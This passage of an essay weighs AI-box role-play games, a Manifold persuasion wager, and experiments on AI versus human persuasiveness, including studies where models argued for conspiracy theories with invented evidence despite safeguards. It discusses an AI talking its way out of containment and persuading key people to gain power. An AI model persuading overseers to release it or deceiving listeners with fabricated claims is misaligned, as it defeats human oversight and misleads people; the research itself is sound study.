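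The gatekeeper must talk to the AI player for the agreed minimum time and may not, for example, turn away and listen to music. Until the time is up, the AI player can lose only by conceding. Many arguments end because someone gets tired or walks off, but the gatekeeper cannot end the conversation that way for two hours. The rule also guarantees the AI player an attentive listener, which Tadepalli thinks current AI systems cannot get on their own.

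In return, the gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, stepping out of character and flatly refusing to be convinced, so he can win even after he runs out of objections. The hospital board, by contrast, changed its sepsis policy once nobody had an objection left. Keeping the AI in therefore doesn't show that the gatekeeper had the better arguments, and if he lets it out, he has done something he could have refused to do even after losing the argument.

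The gatekeeper decides alone. He may not consult real friends or make the AI persuade an imaginary committee, though he may invent advice from friends for the AI to rebut. Members of a real board could discuss the decision without the AI present. Yudkowsky suggested variants in which the AI must persuade several gatekeepers or a majority of them, but said he had no time to run them himself.

The AI player also decides the result of every test. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply that he has supplied one, and the gatekeeper may not answer that it killed the patients. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player decides what the gatekeeper finds, on the assumption that an advanced AI could have rewritten it. This rule takes the game furthest from an ordinary dispute, because the gatekeeper has no evidence except what his opponent tells him,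 whereas the hospital board could try the new policy on two wards.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *About the AI Box Experiment* saw a loophole in the rules that would let the AI player simply declare that he had written a text that would make the gatekeeper want to release the AI. Other rules largely close this loophole. Only a voluntary decision counts as a release, the gatekeeper need not care about anything the AI player stipulates, and the gatekeeper has the final say in any disagreement about the protocol.

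The AI player may not use real-world inducements, such as offering the gatekeeper money or threatening him outside the story. The player also doesn't win by tricking him into typing the words of release, or by getting him to accept something that a real AI could use to escape. One later AI player lost after two hours and twenty minutes despite having, within the story, gained access to the databases of 500 hospitals, obtained live video from people's phones and got nanobots released into the atmosphere. Because the rules are meant to test only persuasion, a player can lose even after getting what a real AI would have needed.

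Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both consent. Yudkowsky told the mailing list that readers of a transcript would say *that* wouldn't have convinced them, and would go on believing that nothing could. This is a fair point, since the AI player might have tried something else on a different gatekeeper. But secrecy also stops outsiders from finding out why a gatekeeper gave in. As a partial remedy, a reader named Hal Finney proposed letting third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand to show how firmly he had made up his mind.

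### Later players

The LessWrong user Tuxedage lost a game as the AI in January 2013. Seven months later, he reported in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that he had won once on each side. As gatekeeper, he persuaded Fjoelsvider to concede and stay in the box. As the AI, he won his release from SoundLogic, who had won all his earlier games as gatekeeper and stood to lose $40.

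Tuxedage had tightened the rules for the game with SoundLogic, so that the gatekeeper had to answer him and could do nothing else at the same time. SoundLogic had put the chance of losing at 1 per cent, then raised it to 10 per cent after hearing about Tuxedage's earlier games. A previous opponent of Tuxedage read the log and confirmed that both players had followed the rules.

Two more gatekeepers then each paid $300 to play, with another $750 due if they released the AI. Tuxedage put his chances at 90 per cent against the first, Alexei, and 85 per cent against the other, who stayed anonymous. He lost both games. If his estimates had been right, he would have lost both only 1.5 per cent of the time, so he was overconfident too.

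The game with Alexei is particularly relevant to disputes because the players had changed the rule about who decides the facts. Alexei, the gatekeeper, feared that an AI player who controlled the imagined world could win too easily, so they agreed that he would control it instead. He could then answer any claim about the consequences of keeping the AI in by saying it was false in that world. Alexei won, and afterwards he believed he would have lost under the original rules. That is one player's guess, but it fits the idea that a listener is much safer when he doesn't have to take the facts from the person arguing with him.

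Tuxedage later won another game and gave his record as three wins and three losses. One of those wins was as gatekeeper, so he won two of his five games as the AI. He said he didn't know whether he had won through skill or luck. He also wondered whether his gatekeepers praised his play because they had paid for it.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a more recent game in which Datawitch began certain of winning but released an AI player called Ra after about four hours. No money was at stake, and the players had not announced the game publicly in advance. They live together but sat in separate rooms and communicated only by text.

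The table counts the games that a player has described first-hand and that have come up so far.

| AI player | Games as the AI | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 5 | 3 |
| Tuxedage | 5 | 2 |
| Fjoelsvider | 1 | 0 |
| Ra | 1 | 1 |
| The player who obtained the hospital databases | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 6 |

Six releases in thirteen reported games is an unreliable estimate of the AI player's success rate, because people are more likely to write up a surprising result. At least two commenters on Datawitch's post said they had once won as gatekeeper, and one of them wondered how many such wins go unreported. Adding their two games lowers the share of releases from 46 to 40 per cent. Tuxedage, who looked at the record in 2013, considered a win for the AI player the exception.

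According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Justin Corwin ran a larger series of 26 games with no time limit. He approached his gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had volunteered, so Corwin's were probably less eager to prove a point. The page reports only that both men won many, but not all, of their games, which is too vague to add to the tally.

### What a release is evidence of

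Yudkowsky leaves it to readers to decide whether his anecdotal evidence is better than nothing. The experiments had no random assignment or control group. The players volunteered, and most came from one small community that already took the danger of AI seriously.

Defenders of the games reply that a representative sample is unnecessary. The games were meant to refute the claim that no words could persuade someone firmly resolved not to be persuaded, and one genuine counterexample is enough to refute it. The counterexample is stronger because the persuader was an ordinary human, and a superhuman AI could presumably do at least as well.

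Yudkowsky's series supports this reply better than the wider tally does, because he reports the results of all five games, including his losses. If each gatekeeper had a 1 per cent chance of releasing the AI, three or more releases would occur in about one of every 100,000 five-game series. Anyone who starts from 1 per cent must either raise that estimate considerably or doubt that the releases were what they seemed.

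Secrecy makes the doubt hard to dispel. A commenter on Datawitch's post points out that a gatekeeper might have accepted a real bribe, or agreed to *say* he had released the AI so that people would take the danger more seriously. Yudkowsky denies having bribed anyone or broken the spirit of the experiment. Collusion would also be an odd explanation, since he went on to lose two games played for much larger sums. Another commenter suggests that a trusted person could read the log and report only whether particular explanations of this kind are true. Tuxedage's checks came close to that, although the checkers had played against him.

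Russell gave way, which shows that some resolute people can be persuaded and should make others less sure of themselves, but it doesn't show that everyone can be persuaded. The amount of money at stake may also matter. Yudkowsky's and Tuxedage's reports indicate that amount for eight of the ten games they played as the AI. All three gatekeepers with $40 or less at stake released the AI, compared with one of the five who had hundreds or thousands of dollars at stake. If the stakes made no difference, a split this lopsided would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The gatekeepers with more at stake may also have differed in other ways. Alexei had his special rule, for instance, and the anonymous gatekeeper had prepared by studying Tuxedage's reports.

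One of Datawitch's critics objects that the gatekeeper obviously knew that no dangerous AI would go free. Datawitch answers that other features of the game favour the gatekeeper, who only has to hold out for two hours, rather than as a full-time job, against an opponent who is not superintelligent. Both points are sound, but nobody knows how far they offset each other. Another commenter compares the games to prisons, where inmates have far longer to work on their guards and yet rarely escape. This gives some reason to doubt that determined talkers usually get out, although guards, unlike the gatekeeper, work in teams and can walk away.

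The games provide even less evidence about whether persuasion produces lasting belief. When someone asked SoundLogic whether he stood by his decision to release the AI, he first said he would rather see how he felt in a week, then, after more thought, said he did not stand by it. The gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in a high-stakes game still favours boxing AI systems where it makes sense. Both gatekeepers released the AI without becoming settled in the view that this was right.

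Tuxedage asked three gatekeepers, before and after the game, how likely a superintelligent AI would be to talk its way past them, and all three gave higher estimates afterwards. SoundLogic, who lost, went from 30 per cent to at least 99. The anonymous gatekeeper, who won, went from 50 per cent to more than 80, and Alexei, who also won, went from 99 per cent to more than 99.9. By conservation of expected evidence, a gatekeeper who could have foreseen that their estimate would rise whoever won should have started with a higher one. More likely, the gatekeepers learned from how hard the conversation was, and a report of who won does not convey that to other people.

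The main limitation of these games as evidence about the four-step argument is that the disputed question had no true answer, because the players made up the facts that determine whether releasing the AI is safe. The games therefore cannot show how much more often a persuader wins when he is right than when he is wrong. Step 1 is that the persuader can win whichever side he takes. The closest the games came to testing this was when Tuxedage talked SoundLogic into releasing an AI and talked Fjoelsvider into staying in the box, but these were two different people, and he failed with others.

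The evidence matters more for containment, the purpose Yudkowsky had in mind, than for human–AI disputes. One commenter argues that if an AI has a 1 per cent chance of talking its way out, no other precaution can make the box more than 99 per cent secure, because the AI could also persuade the guard to switch that precaution off. But if an AI adviser prevailed in only 1 per cent of its disputes with the board, its arguments would pose little threat to the board's judgement.

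### The Manifold wager

*My brush with superhuman persuasion* recounts a 2025 experiment in which the writer of Manifold's newsletter let the site's users try to persuade him, and allowed them to use money. On Manifold, people bet play money on questions, and the person who posed a question decides how it resolves. Yudkowsky had jokingly suggested measuring superhuman persuasion with a market that its owner must resolve NO unless an AI persuades him to resolve YES. The newsletter writer put the site's users in the AI's place to get a human benchmark.

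He allowed any method short of violence or other crimes and promised to try very hard to resolve the market NO. At the start he would have put his chance of doing so at 80 per cent. A couple of hundred people traded, and those who had bet on NO also tried to persuade him. After about a month he resolved it YES. Supporters of YES had pledged about $4,000 to charity, which they paid. He estimated that perhaps half of that would have gone to charity anyway. He also gave weight to personal appeals, particularly from one user he had met during the month.

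The donations make the result harder to interpret, and the rules of the AI-box experiment would have excluded them. If someone offered the hospital's charity $4,000 for changing the sepsis policy, the board might accept, but it would learn nothing about sepsis from the offer. The crowd also had no right answer to argue for in the wager, because YES became correct as soon as he chose it.

A critic in the comments objected that the author had far too much control over the outcome. The critic argued that anyone willing to spend $4,000 could have bought the result, and that a more stubborn person running the same market would have drawn the opposite lesson. The author conceded that he could have set a higher bar, and mentioned another Manifold user who ran an identical market after announcing that he would be harder to persuade. But the author said the experiment would have been pointless if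 he had turned off his notifications and resolved the market NO without reading a word. Every gatekeeper faces the same difficulty, because the experiment only tests something if he is open to giving way, and that openness partly decides the result.

The author concluded that persuasion generally corrects itself, since the harder one side pushed, the harder the other pushed back. That could be reassuring about disputes in which both sides have capable advocates. The critic replied that peer pressure reinforces itself, because each person who joins makes the next more likely to join. One market cannot show which pattern is more common.

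He also concluded that the leading AI systems were not yet superhuman persuaders, but his wager is no evidence for that, because it did not compare an AI with the crowd. It may not have given him a purely human benchmark either, because the most persistent user sent him long daily messages that looked to him partly machine-written, and a commenter thought they read like ChatGPT.

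## Experiments comparing AI and human persuaders

In the AI-box games, a person played the AI. Researchers have since tested real AI systems against human persuaders, and the AI went from losing to winning in about five years. In 2021, IBM's Project Debater could search an archive of 400 million newspaper articles and Wikipedia pages and compose debate speeches. Nature Asia reported that only expert debaters produced better opening statements, but that the system had yet to win a debate. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Noam Slonim of IBM Research called its results "still somewhat inferior on average" to those of expert debaters. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Huang and Wang found AI no more persuasive than human communicators on average, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

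Large language models were at first little more persuasive than people when they wrote single messages. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a comparison of 24 models in which neither GPT-4 nor Claude 3 Opus wrote significantly more persuasive messages than people. But in another experiment, GPT-4's messages were at least as persuasive as those of professional political consultants. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. Results varied widely between studies, and differences in format, model and topic accounted for about 82 per cent of that variation. Other things being equal, conversations were more persuasive than single messages.

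Who decides the winner also matters. Roush and colleagues report that their debating program won 17 of 20 simulated debates, but an AI model judged them, and the human side consisted of cases people had written in advance. Five human debate coaches rated a few of the program's arguments above human-written ones, but those ratings don't show that a listener would have changed her mind.

### Ordinary people as opponents

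Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received sociodemographic data about the participant, and the topics varied in how strongly people hold opinions on them. When participants debated GPT-4 with this data, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards were 81 per cent higher than when they debated a person. This means that when GPT-4 with the data and the human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time.

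Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) reported in a preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, that GPT-4's lead was smaller and not statistically significant without the personal data. The direct comparison between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it is not significant either, so these results do not show that the data gave GPT-4 its advantage. The published article had reported this difference as significant because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected in an *Author Correction*.

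The human debaters in that study had no financial stake in the outcome, so they may not have tried very hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave human persuaders a financial incentive. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader chatted with them about each question and steered them toward one of the answers, which was right half the time. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

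Quiz takers chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. Claude was more persuasive whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers who ignored the persuader would have chosen the answer it argued for half the time on average, so Claude raised agreement by about 17 points and the human persuaders by about 10.

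A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found no significant overall lead over the same human persuaders, although this compared results from two separate studies. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point with each further question, a trend that would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the start. Quiz takers seem to have grown warier of Claude after noticing that it was wrong. Once a participant had stayed confident of the correct answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

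Quiz takers often already knew the answer to a trivia question, so they could tell when they were being misled. A hospital board that deals with one adviser for years might become harder to persuade in the same way, but only if it sometimes knows enough to notice when the adviser is wrong.

### Experts as opponents

Neither of these studies shows that AI can beat people who are good at persuading. The human persuaders in the quiz were online workers who wrote about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a much harder test. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting any data.

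In the first three experiments, each listener rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100. Software then paired the listener at random with an AI or a human persuader for a typed conversation, without revealing which it was. A typical conversation lasted six turns and fourteen minutes, and the listener then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement between their listeners and the control group, adjusted for initial ratings. One percentage point is one point on the agreement scale.

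The AI side included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which the researchers had instructed to rely on facts and evidence. The human side had four groups. The first was a representative sample of online workers. For the second, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth. The third was 56 elite debaters, including four former world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue for and got about eight hours of paid time to research them. The best performers could win £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also received a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI. The fourth group was 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

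| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. Skill helped the humans, since the debaters moved people nearly twice as far as random laypeople did, but no group came close to the AI. The AI also led on each of the ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in 45 of the 49 subgroups of listeners the researchers examined. Its lead was larger among listeners who were initially less favourable to the proposal, and slightly larger among those who knew less about the issue.

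A group average could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers estimated an effect for each person in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates, which covered 275 people, was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9 in those experiments. Because individual results are very noisy (the debaters, for example, had only about 18 conversations each), the estimates pull each person's result towards their group's average. Without this adjustment, three estimates were above the AI's by a margin that would be significant in isolation, but chance would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI. The data therefore show no sign of a human who could match the AI, though they cannot rule out a very rare one.

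The researchers then tried to help the humans catch up. They gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could read its instructions, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. After two four-hour sessions with the tool, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement of about one point was within the range of chance. Compared with the AI conversations in the same experiment, they went from 6.0 points behind to 4.1 behind. (The 4.6 points in the table compare the debaters with the AI's average over three experiments, which was somewhat lower than its result in the first.)

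In the fourth experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, increased donations by 6.6 pence per listener over the control group. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, increased them by 21.3 pence. The 14.7 pence difference came both from persuading more people to give and from larger gifts by those who gave. Clark, in *Import AI 462*, gives the difference as 10.8 pence, the figure in the paper's first version. Either figure is a large relative advantage, but people may be more careful with their votes or their own savings than with a £1 windfall.

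In these experiments, AI was more persuasive than skilled strangers in typed conversation. A hospital consultant who has worked with the board for ten years, by contrast, may have earned a kind of trust that the AI lacks. Spoken conversation could also favour people. In a human–AI dispute, the listener also knows that one party is an AI, and the evidence on whether this matters is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports that people generally rated the same arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites research in which such labels did not reduce the effect of messages on people's attitudes.

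### Why the AI persuades more

The most obvious difference between the AI and the debaters was how much they wrote. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. To test whether this explained the AI's lead, the researchers added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words. It did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted AI and the same as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points in either direction.

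The researchers think the AI's speed gives it an advantage because it can fit more facts into a conversation. They counted checkable factual claims, true or false, and found that the unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. It predicted differences among the human groups about as well as among the AI groups. When the AI had to slow down, listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

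The evidence that speed and length matter is strong, because the researchers varied them experimentally. The evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker, because nobody randomly assigned it and a correlation across 13 averages can be stronger than the correlation across individual conversations. The restricted AI also only tied with the coached debaters despite making more than twice as many claims, which suggests that something else was involved. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies that they made between four and five. In the full data, human persuaders moved listeners slightly further than the AI did for a given number of claims, although this difference could be due to chance.

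Some of the AI's speed advantage also came from the design of the experiment. Nobody could paste text into the chat, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. The researchers needed to prevent people from using AI themselves, but a debater who could paste from a file of prepared passages might have done better.

Making more claims could be more persuasive for several reasons. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a larger number may make it more likely that the listener hears one that addresses her particular doubt. She may also take the number itself as a sign that the case is strong. The reason matters in a dispute. If one of the adviser's 37 claims answers a board member's worry about overnight deterioration, she has learned something about sepsis that she can check. If she gives way because there were 37 of them, she is relying on a number that mostly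 reflects how fast the adviser writes.

The researchers found much less support for explanations based on style. Liu and colleagues had suggested that Claude's lead in the quiz may have come partly from its use of words that express complete certainty, such as "totally". In the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer such words than its human rivals, and controlling for them did not reduce its lead. Human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or attentive listening in 71 per cent of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they had relied on facts.

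### Scale, training and prompting

If the advantage comes from producing information, developers may be able to increase it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments on what makes an AI more persuasive. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The instruction to rely on facts in the main 2026 study came from these results.

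Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of the leading models of early 2025 at 10.6 points, so reaching 20 points through scale alone would take nearly a million times as much computing power. Among commercial models, the relationship between size and persuasiveness was too weak to detect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

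The researchers also tried to train models to be more persuasive. Having a model imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference. In a second method, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model, trained on data from tens of thousands of earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This selection for appeal added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models. A model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

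The same method added only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because these models write very similar replies. Selecting from many arguments makes the chosen one more appealing only to the extent that the arguments differ, so the gain in practice can be much smaller than in the calculation with 100 independent arguments.

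Instructions mattered about as much as this extra training. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible, but often made it less accurate. Some techniques well regarded by campaigners and psychologists, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point. This near-null result from a large study fits the corrected version of Salvi and colleagues' study and suggests that fears about AI exploiting each person's weaknesses have so far been exaggerated, at least for conversations this short.

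Conversation was one of the larger advantages. Talking with an AI moved people 41 to 52 per cent further than reading a 200-word message by the same model. This helps explain why early studies based on single messages found so little difference between AI and people.

### What remains after several months

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 listeners from the expert comparison rated the proposals again. In the conversations they re-rated, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The follow-up was not preregistered, although it used the same statistical models as before.

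Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The studies differ in their models and issues, but they suggest that attitudes return most of the way to where they started within a few months. The effect on donations also faded. When listeners received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

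Some of the effect lasted, which is evidence that the listeners had not just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The AI also kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. Psychologists have found that attitudes formed with little thought tend to fade sooner, so this counts against the idea that the AI's long messages work only by overwhelming people. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would prevent the decline. An AI adviser that speaks to the board every week could renew its influence before it faded, or the board could tire of it, as the quiz takers appeared to do.

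### How far this is from winning any argument

In the first two expert experiments, 48 per cent of listeners who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. An AI that could win any argument would have persuaded almost everyone it talked to, but about half of its listeners still did not support the proposal. Some of those who switched might have done so even after a chat about something else, since people near the middle of a scale often answer slightly differently the second time.

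The experiment also leaves half of step 1 of the four-step argument untested. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue most persuasively, and the AI argued for the same ones, so we don't know how well it would have argued for the opposite positions. Hackenburg and colleagues used a politically balanced set of 707 positions, so their results make it likely that AI can move people in either direction on many issues. But people moved about 9 points on average. They estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive features in their data would move people 15.9 points on average, and initial opponents 26.5. An opponent who started at 20 on the agreement scale would then end up at about 46, which is still slight disagreement.

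One of several reasons to think that persuasion has a ceiling not far above these results is evolutionary. People have depended on persuading each other for as long as they have lived in groups, so natural selection has probably made them good at it, whereas there was little selection pressure for skill in advanced mathematics. An AI might therefore far surpass people in mathematics long before it does so in persuasion. The experiments weaken this argument without refuting it. People evolved to persuade companions face to face, but the AI gained its lead in typed exchanges with strangers, where it could benefit from writing faster than human ancestors ever needed to.

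The listener's capacity may impose a firmer limit. The AI gained about 4 points by going from 12 claims to 37. If each further tripling brought the same gain, the next 4 points would require more than 110 claims. The AI already wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, and three times as many would take well over twenty minutes to read. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories of communication according to which there are hard psychological limits to persuasion. An AI might get past the reading limit by choosing better claims instead of more of them, but the experiments do not show how much that would achieve.

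People's drift back toward their earlier views over several months is a weaker argument for a ceiling on persuasiveness, because it concerns how long persuasion lasts rather than how strong it can be. It would still hinder an AI that needed lasting support, such as one trying to keep people's trust after a scandal.

Others accept that persuasiveness may have a ceiling but think even a slight advantage would be dangerous. Lenin and Napoleon took control of states with only human powers of persuasion, and neither could convince everyone. An AI could advise many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. It could also look for people unusually easy to influence, or persuade only a few in key positions, such as the heads of AI companies. Sceptics reply that leaders like Lenin and Napoleon depended on wars and other crises they had not planned, that the people around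 them limited what they could do, and that societies learn to resist new forms of manipulation. An AI could depend less on luck by waiting, but this would give its opponents more time to adapt.

This argument works best when the AI can choose whom to persuade. In a dispute it usually cannot, because the decision belongs to a particular body, such as the hospital board in the sepsis case. Even so, a modest edge in persuasiveness can have a large effect on a vote. Suppose that all nine board members oppose waiting for test results, and that the adviser talks to each separately and each decides independently. If each has a 34 per cent chance of being persuaded, the rate for the most successful group of human persuaders, a majority favours waiting about 16 per cent of the time. At the AI's rate of 48 per cent, that rises to about 45 per cent. Real board members would influence each other, and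 a vote on hospital policy matters more than an answer in a paid survey, so these figures only illustrate how a majority vote magnifies a difference between persuaders.

The later drift in attitudes also wouldn't help a board that votes at the end of the meeting. Save the Children kept the money the AI had raised, even though the AI's effect on the donors had disappeared a few months later. The new sepsis policy would likewise stay in force until someone put it back on the agenda.

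## Experiments on whether true claims are easier to argue for

Argument could remain informative even if an AI were far more persuasive than any human. If the AI won 90 per cent of its disputes when it was right and 30 per cent when it was wrong, its wins would have a likelihood ratio of 3. The hospital board in the earlier example would then learn more from losing to the AI than from losing to the ordinary consultant, whose wins have a ratio of 2.3. The four-step argument therefore depends more on the size of the truth advantage than on the AI's lead over debaters and canvassers. Contests over British policy proposals can't be used to measure the truth advantage, because nobody can look up which side was right.

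*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect that true claims are easier to argue for, and reasons to expect that they are not. Strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones, and a true claim usually has more and better evidence behind it. But a persuader who is free to invent evidence can choose whatever would be most convincing, and listeners may be unable to tell invented evidence from real evidence during a conversation.

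### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories suit this kind of test because most of them are false and many people half believe them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which short conversations with a language model substantially and durably reduced belief in well-known theories. Variations on those experiments showed that the effect depended mainly on facts and evidence. The researchers then tried the method when few facts were available, in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. In both cases, the conversations lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat. After the attack on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the model relied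 less on evidence and more often urged people to wait for information or consult credible sources.

In all of these conversations, the AI argued against the theory. Costello and colleagues had it argue both sides, in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. People described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated their confidence in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 took part. Committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways, so comparing how easily an AI persuades each group would have mixed those differences up with the effect of truth. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The AI's instructions were the same apart from which side to take, and in three of the four experiments they allowed it to invent evidence.

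The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, but the difference in size was not statistically significant. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o. The rise was 11.9 points and the fall was 12.9, again with no significant difference. The safeguards did little to stop the model from misleading people, since it argued for the theory in 97 per cent of the relevant conversations with or without them.

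In the first experiment, participants also thought better of the AI when it misled them. They rated the strength of its arguments at 4.1 out of 5 when it supported the theory and 3.8 when it opposed it. They also said it had told them more that was new and had been more collaborative when it supported the theory, and they considered it about equally unbiased either way. They may have preferred it partly because it agreed with them, regardless of whether its claims were true, since they had chosen theories they found partly credible. Across all four experiments combined, however, ratings were higher for debunking, so this result is less secure than the shifts in belief.

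The fourth experiment tested four leading models from different developers. The models kept their normal safeguards but had permission to invent evidence. Three of them usually followed their instructions.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
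| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |

These models changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had, although the participants were also younger. Across the three models, the average rise and the average fall in belief were both about 20 points. Claude raised belief the most and had the smallest share of false claims, so making false claims more often did not make a model more convincing.

### What a change of mind reveals

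The spread of individual shifts in belief yields a likelihood ratio, though the average shift does not. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of participants moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side when it argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. If the theories are false, a shift that large has a likelihood ratio of 16/7, or about 2.3. A listener who started at even odds and noticed such a shift in herself should be about 70 per cent confident that the AI was right. This is as informative as a win by the ordinary consultant.

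However, only about one in nine conversations produced a shift that large. A listener who moves less than 40 points should lower her confidence in the AI's side slightly, from 50 to 47 per cent. On average, watching for large shifts would bring an even-handed listener 1 percentage point closer to the truth, compared with 8 points for the ordinary consultant and 0.7 for the superhuman AI in the earlier examples. Small shifts were more common when the AI argued for the theory, so being slightly persuaded is, if anything, weak evidence that the AI is wrong.

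The ratio of 2.3 is also uncertain. With about 550 people in each group, the true value could plausibly be between 1.5 and 3. The researchers decided to examine the distribution of shifts only after seeing the data, although the fourth experiment also found more large changes from debunking. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because participants started at 55 on average. Nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points, but anyone who started at 40 or higher could fall by that much.

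The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a second estimate, using questions with known answers. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet was defending 88.6 per cent of the time when that answer was correct and 45.7 per cent when it was wrong, a ratio of 1.9. For the human persuaders, the figures were 85.1 and 35.4 per cent, a ratio of 2.4. Claude persuaded quiz takers more often than the humans did, but its success was weaker evidence that the answer it defended was correct.

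Even these ratios overstate how informative the arguments were, because quiz takers often knew the answer already. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2 per cent of the time. A persuader who said nothing would therefore have "won" about 70 per cent of the time when assigned the correct answer and 30 per cent when assigned the wrong one, which is also a ratio of 2.4.

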